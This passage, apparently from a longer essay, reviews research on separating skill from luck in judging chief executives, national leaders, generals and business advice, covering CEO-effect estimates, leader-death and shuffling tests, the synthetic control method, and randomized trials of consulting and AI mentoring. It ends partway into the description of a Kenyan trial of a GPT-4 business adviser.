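| Chief-executive effect, percent of variance | Real returns | Random returns |
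|---|---|---|
| Fitza, increase in R-squared | 17.7 | 13.3 |
| Quigley and Graffin, increase in R-squared | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| Quigley and Graffin, increase in adjusted R-squared | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| Quigley and Graffin, multilevel model | 21.8 | 0.1 |

Fitza's subtraction did remove too much, because his simulation made all the variation random. In the real data, the year, industry, firm and chief executive account for nearly half of the variation, and the remaining noise would produce a false effect of about 6 percent instead of 11. Subtracting 6 from 18.0 leaves about 12, close to the adjusted figure.

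### Luck that lasts

Fitza's first simulation used random numbers that were independent from year to year, but luck in business often carries over from one year to the next. Quigley and Graffin concede that their methods do not deal with luck that coincides with a chief executive's tenure. For example, a new chief executive may benefit from a product that a predecessor developed, and Mary Barra inherited an ignition-switch recall when she took over General Motors. Quigley and Graffin expect such luck to cancel out over many chief executives, because it should hide distinctive performance as often as it creates it.

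Luck of this kind averages out across many chief executives, but it still adds to the variance of their results. Suppose half of all chief executives add 2 points to their firm's returns and half subtract 2, and that lasting luck, unrelated to their skill, adds or subtracts another 2. The four equally common results are +4, 0, 0 and −4. Luck has hidden the skill of half the chief executives, as Quigley and Graffin say it would, but it has also doubled the variance from 4 to 8. A researcher who sees only names and returns would attribute all 8 to the chief executives.

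In his rejoinder, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, Fitza (2017) argued that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the chief-executive effect is almost indistinguishable from luck, whichever method the researcher uses. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how luck behaves over time. If luck lasts a year, the effect is between 12 and 22 percent. If luck often lasts as long as a chief executive's tenure, much of that effect could be luck, and better estimation from the same accounts won't settle how much. Looking for jumps in performance when a new chief executive arrives would help a little, but boards tend to dismiss people after bad runs, and results often improve after a bad run anyway.

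Researchers also disagree about how long after a decision to measure its results. Quigley and Graffin found that the estimated effect of chief executives on performance rose slightly when they lagged performance by one year and fell substantially when they lagged it by two or three. A factory that pays off in its eighth year will mostly improve a successor's record.

Quigley, Chirico and Baù (2021), in *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?*, compared 1,501 large private firms with 178 listed ones in Sweden from 1997 to 2013. The chief-executive effect was substantially larger in the private firms, and it stayed larger when they matched firms by industry, size and profitability. Bolinger, Brookman and Thistle analysed 2,687 chief executives and 11,501 other senior managers at American firms between 2004 and 2017 and found that the other managers mattered,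 but less than the chief executives. Neither comparison shows how much of the effect is due to skill. A private firm with a few large customers, for instance, might have longer runs of good and bad luck.

Even the highest estimate says little about any one person. In Quigley and Graffin's multilevel model the variance between chief executives is 13.7 and the variance of yearly noise is 32.0. If a chief executive beats expectations by 5 points a year for four years, the best estimate of the part that belongs to that tenure is

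5 × 13.7 / (13.7 + 32.0/4) = 3.2 points

That figure still includes any lasting luck, and it covers everything a chief executive does, including hiring and cutting costs as well as strategy.

### How long a firm must stay ahead

Popular business books often start from firms that have outperformed for ten years or more, on the assumption that luck can't last that long. Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, tested that assumption on American companies from 1965 to 2008. Their benchmark was a Markov chain, a random process in which a firm's chance of moving to any given percentile rank depends only on its current rank.

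*Where Have You Gone Joe DiMaggio*, in Ivey Business Journal, describes an earlier version of the study, which used about 220,000 firm-years from 1966 to 2006. The team sorted firms into tenths each year by return on assets, controlling for industry, size and other factors, and counted how often firms in each tenth stayed there or moved to each of the others. A firm in the top tenth had a 49 percent chance of being there again a year later and a 2 percent chance of dropping to the bottom tenth. The team then simulated the histories of more than 17,000 firms a thousand times, drawing each firm's next tenth at random according to those frequencies.

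Long streaks are far more common than intuition suggests because firms tend to keep their rank from one year to the next. If ranks were independent from year to year, a firm would have a one in ten billion chance of spending ten straight years in the top tenth. If a firm in the top tenth has a 49 percent chance of staying there each year, the probability is about one in 6,000. At those odds, about three of the 17,000 firms with ten-year records would do so by chance alone.

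A firm with ten years of data was unlikely to reach the top tenth in four of them by chance, at 90 percent confidence. But so many firms have ten years of data that more than half of those meeting this standard would be false positives. Getting the share of false positives below 10 percent required all ten years in the top tenth. Over the full 41 years, the requirement was 15. The drug company Merck had 22. Eli Lilly had only nine, but it stayed in the top four tenths for 40 of the 41 years, which the team counted as a different kind of exceptional performance.

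The team then checked 228 companies that eleven well-known studies had presented as models of success. Only 30 met both the confidence and false-positive standards. Three of the 30 came from *In Search of Excellence* and none from *Good to Great*.

As the team says, this does not show that the other companies were lucky. The die is loaded to match what real firms did, so if skilled firms tend to stay on top, the 49 percent already includes some of their skill, and a skilled firm can fail the test. A lucky firm can also pass it. For example, a mining company may have one rich deposit that lasts 30 years, and a chain that looks back only one year does not account for luck that lasts that long. Still, the 2012 paper found more sustained high performers than its chain would generate, so something beyond that process affected some firms. In *Good, great, or lucky?*, Polson and Scott (2012) applied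 a different statistical method to 53,038 firms in 93 countries and reached a similar view. They found that demonstrably superior performance was rare after allowing for the number of firms searched and the dependence of each year's results on earlier ones.

Identifying exceptional firms doesn't show what advice made them exceptional. Raynor and Ahmed later identified 344 exceptional companies among more than 25,000. According to Consulting Magazine's *The Three Rules How Exceptional Companies Think* (2013), they spent more than five years on research without finding a consistent pattern in how those companies behaved. They arrived at the rules in their book's title only after changing their approach.

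### Long leads without skill

Accumulated luck can keep one firm ahead for decades. Denrell (2004), in *Random walks and sustained competitive advantage*, modeled rival firms whose costs follow a random walk, meaning that each year's random change adds to all the earlier ones. Firms with lower costs sell more and earn more. The firms start with equal ability, yet lasting differences in profit are very likely.

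The mathematics is easiest to see with two identical firms. Each year a fair coin decides which firm gains one unit of advantage over the other, and these advantages accumulate without fading. The table gives the chance of each possible split of twenty years in the lead between the two firms. A tied year counts for the firm that led the year before.

| Years in front, out of 20 | Probability |
|---|---|
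| One firm 20, the other 0 | 35% |
| 18 and 2 | 19% |
| 16 and 4 | 15% |
| 14 and 6 | 13% |
| 12 and 8 | 12% |
| 10 and 10 | 6% |

An even split of the 20 years is the least likely result, and in more than two-thirds of cases one firm leads for at least 16 of them. Most people would expect a lead that depends on luck to change hands repeatedly. Denrell points out that a long lead can therefore persuade observers even when it is weak evidence of a real difference between the firms.

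Success can also bring in resources that make further success more likely, a process called cumulative advantage. Suppose half of all firms are skilled, and a skilled firm wins an open contest with probability 0.6 and an unskilled one with probability 0.4. In an industry where firms compete afresh every year, a firm that has come first four years running has an 84 percent chance of being skilled. In an industry where the first year's winner keeps its customers for good, a firm that has come first for ten years has a 60 percent chance, because only the first year was a contest.

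Denrell, Fang and Zhao (2013), in *Inferring superior capabilities from sustained superior performance*, propose a Bayesian correction for this. In its simplest form it is

odds of skill after the record = odds of skill before × P(record | skilled, *a*) / P(record | unskilled, *a*)

where *a* is the strength of cumulative advantage. The evaluator has to work out both probabilities for the setting in which the firm earned its record. If nobody knows *a*, a very long streak is itself a sign that *a* is high. Denrell and colleagues show with simulated and real data that a firm with a longer run of superior performance can be less likely to have superior capabilities than a firm with a shorter run.

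An early failure can even make a record more impressive. Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, imagine equal numbers of strong and weak agents, who first succeed with probability 0.6 and 0.4. Success brings resources that narrow the gap, raising the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.595. An agent that succeeds twice in a row therefore has a 64 percent chance of being strong. After a failure, the strong succeed with probability 0.5. If the weak succeed with probability 0.2 after failing, an agent that fails and then succeeds has a 63 percent chance of being strong, about the same as after two successes. If the weak succeed with probability 0.05 after failing, that chance rises to 87 percent.

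One study found the same pattern in hockey and music. Among Canadian hockey players who reached the top professional league, those whom the junior league had passed over scored more points and earned more than those it had selected. Among songs that ended with the same market share in a music download experiment, those that started out unpopular were of higher quality than those that started out popular. But the pattern can reverse if failure holds back the strong more than the weak, so an evaluator needs to know how success and failure affect later results.

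### Extreme successes

Business reputations often rest on a single bold call, such as a bet on a new product or the prediction of a crash. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argue that getting such a call right can be a sign of poor judgment, because people who overreact to weak evidence make more extreme predictions and so account for many of the extreme predictions that come true.

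In a hypothetical market that crashes one year in twenty, 80 of 100 forecasters are cautious and 20 are bold. The cautious forecasters predict one crash in ten and wrongly predict a crash in 1 percent of ordinary years. The bold ones predict six crashes in ten but also wrongly predict one in half of all ordinary years. When a crash comes, 8 cautious forecasters and 12 bold ones will have predicted it. Bold forecasters are a fifth of the field but three-fifths of those who predicted the crash, even though they are wrong in about half of all years and the cautious ones are wrong in about 5 percent.

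Denrell and Fang found the effect in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts of interest rates and inflation published in the *Wall Street Journal*. *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) reports that the most conventional forecasters were the most accurate overall, but people regarded those with one or two spectacular hits as the real sages, even though their forecasts were wrong more often than not. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Liu and De Rond, 2016) reviews research that helps explain this admiration, showing that people are quicker to see bad luck in a failure than good luck in a success.

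Accuracy is the wrong measure for some strategists. An investor whose bets return fifty times the stake one time in twenty, and nothing otherwise, is usually wrong but gets back two and a half times her money on average. To tell her from someone who bets on everything, an evaluator would need a complete list of her bets and what each one returned. Executives and consultants rarely keep such a list, but an AI system's developer could, because software can log every recommendation on the day it is made.

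### An AI adviser with thousands of clients

If ten thousand firms used the same AI adviser for ten years and all published accounts, their combined record would in one respect be better than any chief executive's. A lawsuit or a lucky patent can affect the results of one person's whole tenure, but it would affect only one of the ten thousand firms, so lasting luck of that kind would largely average out. Researchers have made limited use of the same idea with people. Quigley and colleagues mention a 2008 study of chief executives who had each run several firms, which found a larger effect than in the general population.

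Events such as recessions affect many clients at once, so ten thousand clients provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. The adviser could make their results even more alike. If it tends to recommend borrowing to expand, its clients will all do well while interest rates stay low and all suffer when rates rise.

A more serious problem is that firms decide whether and when to use the adviser. The table of movements between tenths in the Ivey Business Journal article shows how misleading this could be. With the tenths numbered from 0 at the bottom to 9 at the top, firms in the bottom tenth averaged 1.6 a year later, and firms in the top tenth averaged 7.4. Bottom-tenth firms that signed up would therefore rise by about 1.6 tenths on average within a year even if the advice were worthless, and top-tenth firms would fall by about as much even if it were harmless.

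Researchers could compare each client with a non-client that had the same size, industry and recent profits. This would control for differences that appear in the accounts. But two firms with identical accounts may differ in how well their managers run meetings or judge a market, and better managers might be quicker to try a new tool and better at ignoring its bad suggestions. Cumulative advantage would increase the bias, because an adviser with a few early successes would attract stronger clients, as a successful venture capital fund attracts better start-ups.

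If nearly every firm used the adviser, almost no firms would be left to compare them with. Variance decomposition would count any general gain as part of the calendar-year effect, along with the business cycle. Rankings would not show the gain at all, since only a tenth of firms can be in the top tenth however good their advice is.

The record would be most useful as evidence against the claim that the adviser brings large gains. If clients did no better than similar non-clients, even though there was good reason to think that the better-managed firms had signed up, that claim would be hard to maintain. Good results would be harder to interpret, because better-managed firms might have done well anyway. They would also mostly compare the adviser with whatever advice ordinary firms get, which is a much lower standard than the best human strategists. A developer could deal with the selection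 problem by randomly choosing which applicants got access first, but this would not raise the standard of comparison.

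## The records of heads of government and generals

Researchers who study chief executives can compare tens of thousands of firm-years. Countries and wars provide far fewer cases, and they differ in ways that are hard to measure. Leaders can affect the economy, but a good economy can also keep leaders in office whether or not they contributed to it. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president during a boom, and fast growth makes coups less likely.

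### Leaders who died in office

In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) treated leaders' deaths from illness or accident as chance changes of leader, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Their data covered 1,108 national leaders of 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because trouble in the country may have prompted the killing. They had usable growth figures for 57 of the remaining deaths. Most of these leaders died of illness, but Harold Holt of Australia drowned while skin-diving, and Don Stephen Senanayake of Sri Lanka died after a horse threw him.

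For each death they compared average growth over the five years before with average growth over the five years after, ignoring the year of the death itself. Growth varies a great deal anyway, so they asked whether the change was bigger than the country's ordinary ups and downs would produce. Their measure was

J = average over all deaths of (growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/T)

where T is five years and σ² is the variance of the country's yearly growth. Two five-year averages of pure noise have an average squared difference of 2σ²/T, so J should be about 1 if leaders make no difference. It came to 1.31. Chance alone would produce a value that high 5.7 percent of the time. A second test, which ranked each change against changes in the same country at other times, put that figure at 1.7 percent. When Jones and Olken pretended that the leaders had died five or six years earlier, they found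 nothing unusual.

The excess over 1 gives the size of the effect. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds

σ √((J − 1)/T) = 6.0 × √(0.312/5) = 1.5 percentage points

to growth each year, which would make an economy about 16 percent larger after a decade. The deaths did not raise or lower growth on average, because some countries did better afterwards and others did worse. China's growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after him.

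The effect on growth came from autocracies. For the 29 autocrats J was 1.62, which implies 2.1 points of growth for one standard deviation of quality. For the 22 democratic leaders it was 1.00, the value expected by chance. The effect was especially strong for the nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. Democratic institutions may limit what leaders can do, or elections may pick leaders of similar quality. The test can't distinguish these explanations because it detects only differences between a leader and the successor. Inflation also changed after autocrats died. Jones and Olken found no change in armed conflict, but wars are rare enough that they may have missed a real effect.

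They had shown that national leaders differ, but not which ones were good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate the contribution of every national leader since 1950 and found that few had a statistically significant one. They call average growth during a leader's time in office, the figure most people would use, "largely useless" as a measure of what the leader contributed. They also found that autocrats were no more likely than democrats to have a significant effect, so the evidence for a difference between the two kinds of government is weaker than the evidence that leaders matter in at least some countries.

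### Reshuffling the terms of office

A study of only 57 deaths leaves out most changes of leader. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, proposed a test that uses all of them. As in the chief-executive studies, they first measure how much of the variance in growth the leaders' terms explain. Then they randomly shuffle the order of the leaders within each country, keeping the length of each term, and recalculate. They repeat this many times. If the real terms explain more than almost all of the shuffled ones, that is evidence that leaders differ in their effect on growth.

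Suppose leader A governs for two years with growth of 4 percent in each, and leader B follows for one year with growth of 1 percent. Each leader's average growth then explains all of the variation. If the order were reversed, B would get the first 4 and A would get the other 4 and the 1, and their averages would explain only a quarter of it. Comparing the real order with other possible orders can provide real evidence across hundreds of terms, but it proves nothing for one country with two leaders, because there are only two possible orders and the real one has an even chance of fitting better even if leaders have no effect.

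Shuffling also accounts for much of the lasting luck that troubled the chief-executive studies. An eight-year boom makes any leader whose term falls inside it look good, and this happens as often in the shuffled data as in the real data. The false effect can be large. American mayors' terms appear to explain 60.8 percent of the variation in local employment growth, but randomly shuffled terms explain 60.6 percent.

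| Leaders and outcome | Variance explained by real terms | Average for shuffled terms | Share of shuffles that beat the real terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| World leaders, economic growth | 27.5% | 24.4% | 0.3% |
| Leaders of countries that were always autocracies | 17.6% | 14.9% | 5.3% |
| Leaders of countries that were always democracies | 38.9% | 39.1% | 50.6% |
| US mayors, local employment | 60.8% | 60.6% | 42.9% |
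| US chief executives, return on assets | 13.6% | 14.7% | 41.1% |
| American football coaches, games won | 35.0% | 31.8% | 1.5% |
| Professional basketball coaches, games won | 41.5% | 31.5% | under 0.1% |

The gap between the real and shuffled figures understates the effect of leaders, because a shuffled term still overlaps with parts of real ones. Berry and Fowler used simulations to convert the gap into an effect size and estimated that leaders account for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries. One standard deviation of leader quality then corresponds to about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, almost the same as Jones and Olken's estimate from leaders' deaths. American governors seemed to affect state revenue, federal aid and property crime but not income or jobs. *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context* (Smith and Gray, 2021) adapts the test to pre-modern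 rulers.

The test found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' results, although it had more statistical power here than it had for world leaders. Only one of nine measures, the firm's cash holdings, passed the usual 5 percent threshold, and nine independent tests of measures that chief executives don't affect would produce at least one such pass 37 percent of the time. Boards may hire people of similar ability, in which case replacing the chief executive with a random person could still be a disaster. Berry and Fowler also credit leaders only with results in the years they serve, which counts against strategists in particular.

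Coaches affected how often their teams won in every sport that Berry and Fowler studied. Because sport has clear goals and hundreds of games, the test can even be used to assess one person. Bill Belichick had coached the New England Patriots for 17 seasons by the end of the data, and his teams were 18 percentage points more likely to win a game than an average coach's, after adjusting for opponents and home advantage. Belichick attracts attention because of his record, so Berry and Fowler asked how often any coach would match it by luck. They simulated 10,000 leagues in which coaches made no difference, and in five of them a coach was as successful over 17 seasons.

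Shorter records were much less convincing. Adam Walsh's 1945 season was the best first season in the league's history, but 62 percent of the simulated leagues produced one at least as good. Walsh had a poor second season and never coached professionally again. No coach's record passed the test until the fifth season. A president who serves one four-year term, with one economy and perhaps one war, leaves much less evidence than a football coach with five seasons.

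### Building the missing history

The synthetic control method estimates the effect of a single event on a single place by combining data from other places to approximate what would have happened without the event. Abadie and Gardeazabal (2003), in *The Economic Costs of Conflict*, applied it to terrorism in the Basque Country and found that income per head fell by about 10 percentage points relative to a synthetic region without terrorism. In an earlier version, Abadie and Gardeazabal (2001) reported that the gap seemed to widen when attacks surged.

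The best-known application is to German reunification. In October 1990 West Germany merged with East Germany, where output per head was about a third as high. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2011), in *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method*, estimated how rich West Germans would have been without the merger.

The researcher begins with a pool of comparison countries that did not go through the event. No single country resembles West Germany closely enough, so the next step is to look for a weighted average that does. The weights must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which stops the method from extrapolating beyond the countries in the pool. Subject to that, a computer chooses the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

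Σ v<sub>m</sub> (X<sub>1m</sub> − Σ w<sub>j</sub> X<sub>jm</sub>)²

X<sub>1m</sub> is West Germany's value on characteristic m before 1990, X<sub>jm</sub> is country j's value, and v<sub>m</sub> is larger for characteristics that predict income better. *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2025) reprints the published weights, which are 0.42 for Austria, 0.22 for the United States, 0.16 for Japan, 0.11 for Switzerland and 0.09 for the Netherlands. The other 11 countries in the pool get zero.

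| Before reunification | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany | Average of the 16 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head (dollars) | 15,809 | 15,802 | 15,038 |
| Trade openness | 56.8 | 56.9 | 35.3 |
| Inflation | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Schooling | 55.5 | 55.2 | 44.4 |
| Investment | 27.0 | 27.0 | 25.7 |

The estimated effect in any later year is West Germany's actual income minus the same weighted average of the other countries' incomes. In the 2011 version, the two are almost equal from 1960 to 1990 and diverge from 1992. Abadie and colleagues put the cost at about $1,400 per person per year between 1990 and 2003, roughly 7 percent of income in 1990.

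A gap like this might have appeared without reunification, so they ran placebo tests, which apply the method where there should be no effect. When they pretended that reunification had happened in 1970 or 1980, no gap opened. They also pretended that each comparison country had reunified in 1990 and built a synthetic version of it. Some countries can't be matched closely this way. Switzerland, for example, was the richest in the pool for most of the period before 1990, and no average of poorer countries can be as rich. They therefore divided the size of each country's gap after 1990 by the size of its gap before, and West Germany had the largest ratio. If the label "reunified" had gone to one of the 17 countries at random, the chance of its landing on the one with the largest ratio would be 1 in 17, or 5.9 percent, which is the lowest probability this test can give with 17 countries.

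Later checks have weakened the result without overturning it. Klößner et al., in *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited*, found that several robustness checks changed with the software or even the order of the variables, and that the result depended heavily on the United States. Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, pointed out that the income figures included inflation, although the original article described them as real. Abadie and colleagues corrected the label in their appendix and repeated the analysis with inflation removed. West Germany still came first of 17, but its ratio dropped from around 15 to around 4. Francis also recalculated real incomes using each year from 1960 to 2003 in turn as the base year for prices, and only 8 of the 44 versions were significant even at the 10 percent level.

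Francis also objects to the choice of comparison countries. Abadie and colleagues excluded Finland and Sweden because of their financial crises in the early 1990s, and they say this hardly matters because both would get zero weight in the synthetic West Germany. Zero weights would leave the estimate unchanged, but the exclusion could still affect the placebo test. If both countries had shown larger ratios than West Germany, West Germany would have ranked third of 19, and the 5.9 percent would have become 15.8 percent.

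The method fails when a decision affects every comparison unit. Suppose a policy costs the country that adopts it 10 percent of its income and costs each of its neighbours 4 percent through lost trade. The income of the synthetic country built from those neighbours also falls by 4 percent, so the estimated cost is 6 percent. If the policy costs everyone 10 percent, the estimate is zero. Abadie and colleagues note that reunification may have hurt the countries in their synthetic Germany, in which case they underestimated its cost. This problem is worst for the largest strategic decisions. A great power's decision to start a world war, or to build a new kind of weapon, leaves no unaffected countries of similar size for comparison.

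Even a perfect synthetic control would show only what would have happened without the decision given the luck that actually occurred, and it measures one outcome at a time. A German chancellor who wanted a united country and expected it to be expensive could accept the whole estimate and still think the advice to reunify was sound.

### Five victories in a row

Estimates of military skill have to cope with even fewer cases, as a well-known story illustrates. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Enrico Fermi supposedly asked General Leslie Groves what makes a general great. Groves said that winning five battles in a row would do it, and that about three generals in a hundred were great. Fermi replied that if opposing forces are roughly equal, a general has a one in two chance of winning each battle, and the chance of winning five running is

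(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 percent

so luck alone would produce Groves's number of great generals.

The story is poorly sourced. The version with Fermi and Groves was circulating among physicists by 2003, some sixty years after the supposed conversation, and nobody seems to have traced it to an account by either man. In *"Great generals" and mathematics*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, an anonymous writer tells the same story about an unnamed military man and an unnamed mathematician and can't remember where it came from. It is safest to treat the exchange as a parable.

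The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that luck is enough to explain the number of great generals, not that skill is absent. Suppose one general in ten wins 70 percent of his battles and the others win just under 48 percent, so that the average is still one half. Then 3.9 percent of generals would win their first five battles, instead of the 3.1 percent expected from luck alone. An offhand estimate like Groves's is too rough to distinguish the two figures, yet 43 percent of the generals with five straight wins would be the skilled ones.

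It also understates how likely a general with a long career is to have a winning streak by luck. The chance of winning five in a row somewhere in ten even battles is 10.9 percent, more than three times the chance of winning the first five. Real battles are rarely even, and a general with twice as many men as his opponent will win streaks that are weak evidence of good judgment.

Ethan Arsht (2017), in *Napoleon was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves it*, tried to allow for this with a statistic from baseball. He gathered data on thousands of battles from Wikipedia and estimated how likely an average general would have been to win each one, mainly from the relative sizes of the armies. If an average general would win a battle 40 percent of the time, a commander gains 0.6 for winning it and loses 0.4 for losing it. Napoleon's total was far higher than anyone else's, and the Confederate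 general Robert E. Lee's was below average.

Controlling for army size leaves out the quality of the troops, their weapons and their supplies, so a general who inherits a superb army gets the credit for it, much as a chief executive gets the credit for a predecessor's product. Army sizes in old chronicles are often guesses. The totals also favour commanders who fought many battles. Defeats end most careers early, but Napoleon, as emperor, could keep himself in command. The most serious problem for judging strategy is that the method scores individual battles. In 1812 Napoleon won at Borodino and occupied Moscow, then lost most of his army on the way home, and a count of battles would record much of that campaign as a success.

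### Betts's defence of strategy

In *Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), the American political scientist Richard Betts asked whether military strategy is possible. By strategy he means a plan for how using force will produce the political result a government wants. He sets out a series of objections to the idea and answers each one. Two of the objections concern whether anyone can recognise a good strategist.

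One objection is that success is luck. Nobody can say in advance which risks are reasonable, because a clever person can justify almost any plan, and nothing disproves the justification before the fighting starts. Afterwards, people confuse what they now know with what the strategist could have known. Britain's choice to fight on in the summer of 1940 looks wise now because the Soviet Union and the United States later joined the war against Germany, but nobody in London could count on either.

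Betts concedes much of this, but argues that strategy deals in odds, and that a gamble can be sensible or foolish given the odds at the time, whatever its outcome. Even a gamble at long odds can be worth taking if the alternatives are bad enough. This argument preserves the idea of a good decision but makes good decisions harder to identify, because a critic would need to know both the odds and how much the government cared about what it stood to lose before calling a failed gamble foolish.

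The other objection is that results don't follow plans. Wars are complicated, enemies react, and a small accident can change everything after it, so the outcome has little to do with the strategist's plan. Some writers support this with chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. Betts answers that war often behaves this way but not always, and that some causes do produce their expected effects. If nothing in war were predictable, analysing it would be pointless and the sceptics' own advice would be worthless. Governments still have to decide whether and how to fight, and killing people with no idea how that will achieve anything is indefensible.

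The last argument shows that governments need strategy, but not that anyone is good at it. Betts concludes that sensible strategy is possible but difficult and risky, and that a plan that worked in one war may fail in another that looks similar. If he is right, even a long record of successful campaigns is only weak evidence of how a commander will do in the next one.

### Judging arguments about what did not happen

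Historians assessing a decision must usually argue without statistics about what the alternative would have led to. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin set out six criteria for such arguments in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). One such argument is that Germany would have defeated the Soviet Union if Britain had made peace in May 1940.

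- **Clarity.** The argument has to specify what changes and what follows. "Made peace" could mean a truce or an alliance, and "defeated" could mean the fall of Moscow or a Soviet surrender.
- **Logical consistency.** The assumptions that connect the change to the result must be compatible with each other and with the change. A historian can't assume that a Britain at peace with Germany would have shipped tanks to Stalin anyway.
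- **Historical consistency.** The change should alter as little of the known record as possible. The British War Cabinet did discuss an approach to Italy about peace terms in late May 1940, so this one requires a different decision at a real meeting. A Britain without a navy would require rewriting centuries.
- **Theoretical consistency.** The connecting assumptions should agree with well-established theory, such as the advantage of fighting on one front.
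- **Statistical consistency.** They should also agree with well-established statistical patterns, for example in how often invaders of large countries win.
- **Projectability.** The same assumptions should have implications that someone can check against other evidence. If the argument is that Germany needed the divisions it kept in the west, then German supply records should show that the eastern armies could have fed and fuelled them.

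The criteria are useful for exposing bad arguments. A claim that is inconsistent or requires changing much of European history deserves little weight, however confident its author is. But two historians can meet all six criteria and still disagree about what would have happened, since well-established theories and patterns rarely settle a particular case. Projectability comes closest to a real test, but its evidence bears on the assumptions rather than the outcome. To score the counterfactual, someone would have to rerun history with the other decision, which is possible only in a simulated world.

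## Experiments that give advice to some and not to others

Nobody can rerun the summer of 1940, but an experiment on several hundred small firms is a partial substitute. A researcher decides by coin toss which firms get advice and later compares the two groups. The difference between their average results estimates the average effect of the advice, without the selection bias of the archive studies.

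The trial still can't show what the advice did for any one owner. It needs enough firms for luck to even out, an outcome measure that means the same thing in each firm, and time for the advice to work. Advice to one firm must also not change another firm's results, but strategic advice often does.

### Consultants in Indian textile mills

Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013), in *Does Management Matter?*, gave free consulting to randomly chosen Indian textile plants. The trial covered 28 plants in 17 cotton-weaving firms, which had 270 employees on average. Consultants from a large international company diagnosed problems in all the plants, but only the treated plants got help carrying out the recommendations.

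Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 percent in the first year. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of such trials, defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and annual profit rose by about $325,000. The consultants said they would normally have charged around $250,000, so the advice would have paid for itself within a year at full price. Plants that received only the diagnosis typically didn't adopt the more complex practices, so the trial is evidence for advice combined with hands-on help. An AI system that only writes a report, even an excellent one, might do no better than the diagnosis did.

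The team went back nine years after the experiment. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that the treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time. But the control plants had also let practices lapse, and the remaining gap between the two groups was 19.7 percentage points, according to a World Bank blog post by one of the team. The treated plants still performed better. They had also cut their workforce by about a quarter, which raised the number of looms per employee by 26.7 percent.

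This trial comes closest of these to the timescale of strategy, but its advice was not strategic. The consultants told the mills to record defects and machine downtime, control their stock and hold daily meetings. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomised trials, reports that owners had apparently either not heard of such practices or not believed they would be profitable. The practices had already worked in other factories, and they don't depend on guessing what a competitor will do. Seventeen firms were enough to detect an effect because the mills did similar work and the gains were large. A board deciding whether to enter a foreign market can't count on having similar firms to compare or on large gains.

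### Teaching founders to test their ideas

Another series of trials comes closer to testing strategic advice, because the participants were deciding what business to be in. The first, reported in *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* (2020), followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. Every founder attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether an idea was feasible. Half of them also learned to write down a theory of why their idea should work, derive predictions from it and test them.

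*A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined that trial with three more in Milan, Turin and London, covering 759 firms in total. One London founder had a theory that customers don't understand electronics and only want their problem solved. He tested it by advertising memory cards as solutions for particular devices instead of as products. The cards sold much better and grew to a third of his business.

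Research assistants phoned the founders about every four weeks for up to 16 months, or nine months in London. Firms whose founders had learned the scientific approach were 9.8 percentage points more likely to abandon their project, and did so about 2.7 weeks earlier. In the first trial alone, the difference in abandonment was 3.5 points and could easily have been chance. Trained founders in that trial also made a larger number of radical changes to their business model, but this did not happen in any of the later trials. Across all four trials, trained founders were more likely to make exactly one such change and less likely to make more than two.

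The trained firms earned €6,999 more than the others on average, and the reported probability of chance alone producing so large a gap was 3 percent. The evidence is weaker than this suggests because revenue varied so widely. It averaged €15,754 with a standard deviation of €83,052, so a plain comparison of two groups of this size has a standard error of about €6,000. The published standard error is lower because the team adjusted for differences between trials and instructors and calculated errors by teaching group. One firm's revenue was €1,489,026, and moving that firm from one group to the other would change the gap by about €7,800, more than the estimated gain.

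The rise in abandoned projects is better established but harder to interpret. Camuffo and colleagues count it as a success, because founders who drop a bad idea can put their time and money into a better one. But nobody can observe what the abandoned projects would have earned, so the trial can't confirm that founders were right to drop them. A course that only made people timid would also increase the number of abandoned projects.

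Bailey, Fehder and colleagues found the same tendency in 553 American science and technology start-ups (*Learning to Quit?*, 2024). Founders who took a short, intensive training programme were more likely to close their firms, and closed them sooner. Among surviving firms, those with trained founders were more likely to raise outside money.

Comparing only the surviving firms loses the benefit of random assignment. Suppose each group has 50 strong firms, each with a 60 percent chance of raising money, and 50 weak firms, each with a 20 percent chance. Without training, 40 of the 100 raise money. If training does nothing except persuade half the weak firms to close, 35 of the remaining 75 do, or 47 percent. The trained survivors look more successful although no firm's chances have improved. Counting every firm that entered the trial, as the Italian and British trials did for revenue, avoids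 this mistake.

### Trials of AI advice

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the first large trial of an AI business adviser, which was run with small firms in Kenya. The trial recruited 640 entrepreneurs through Facebook advertisements from May 2023, with businesses that ranged from poultry farms to fast-food outlets. The treated group could send questions over WhatsApp to a mentor built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which replied with three to five practical suggestions. The control group got a standard business guide, so that both groups received some help and had the same reason to exaggerate their results.

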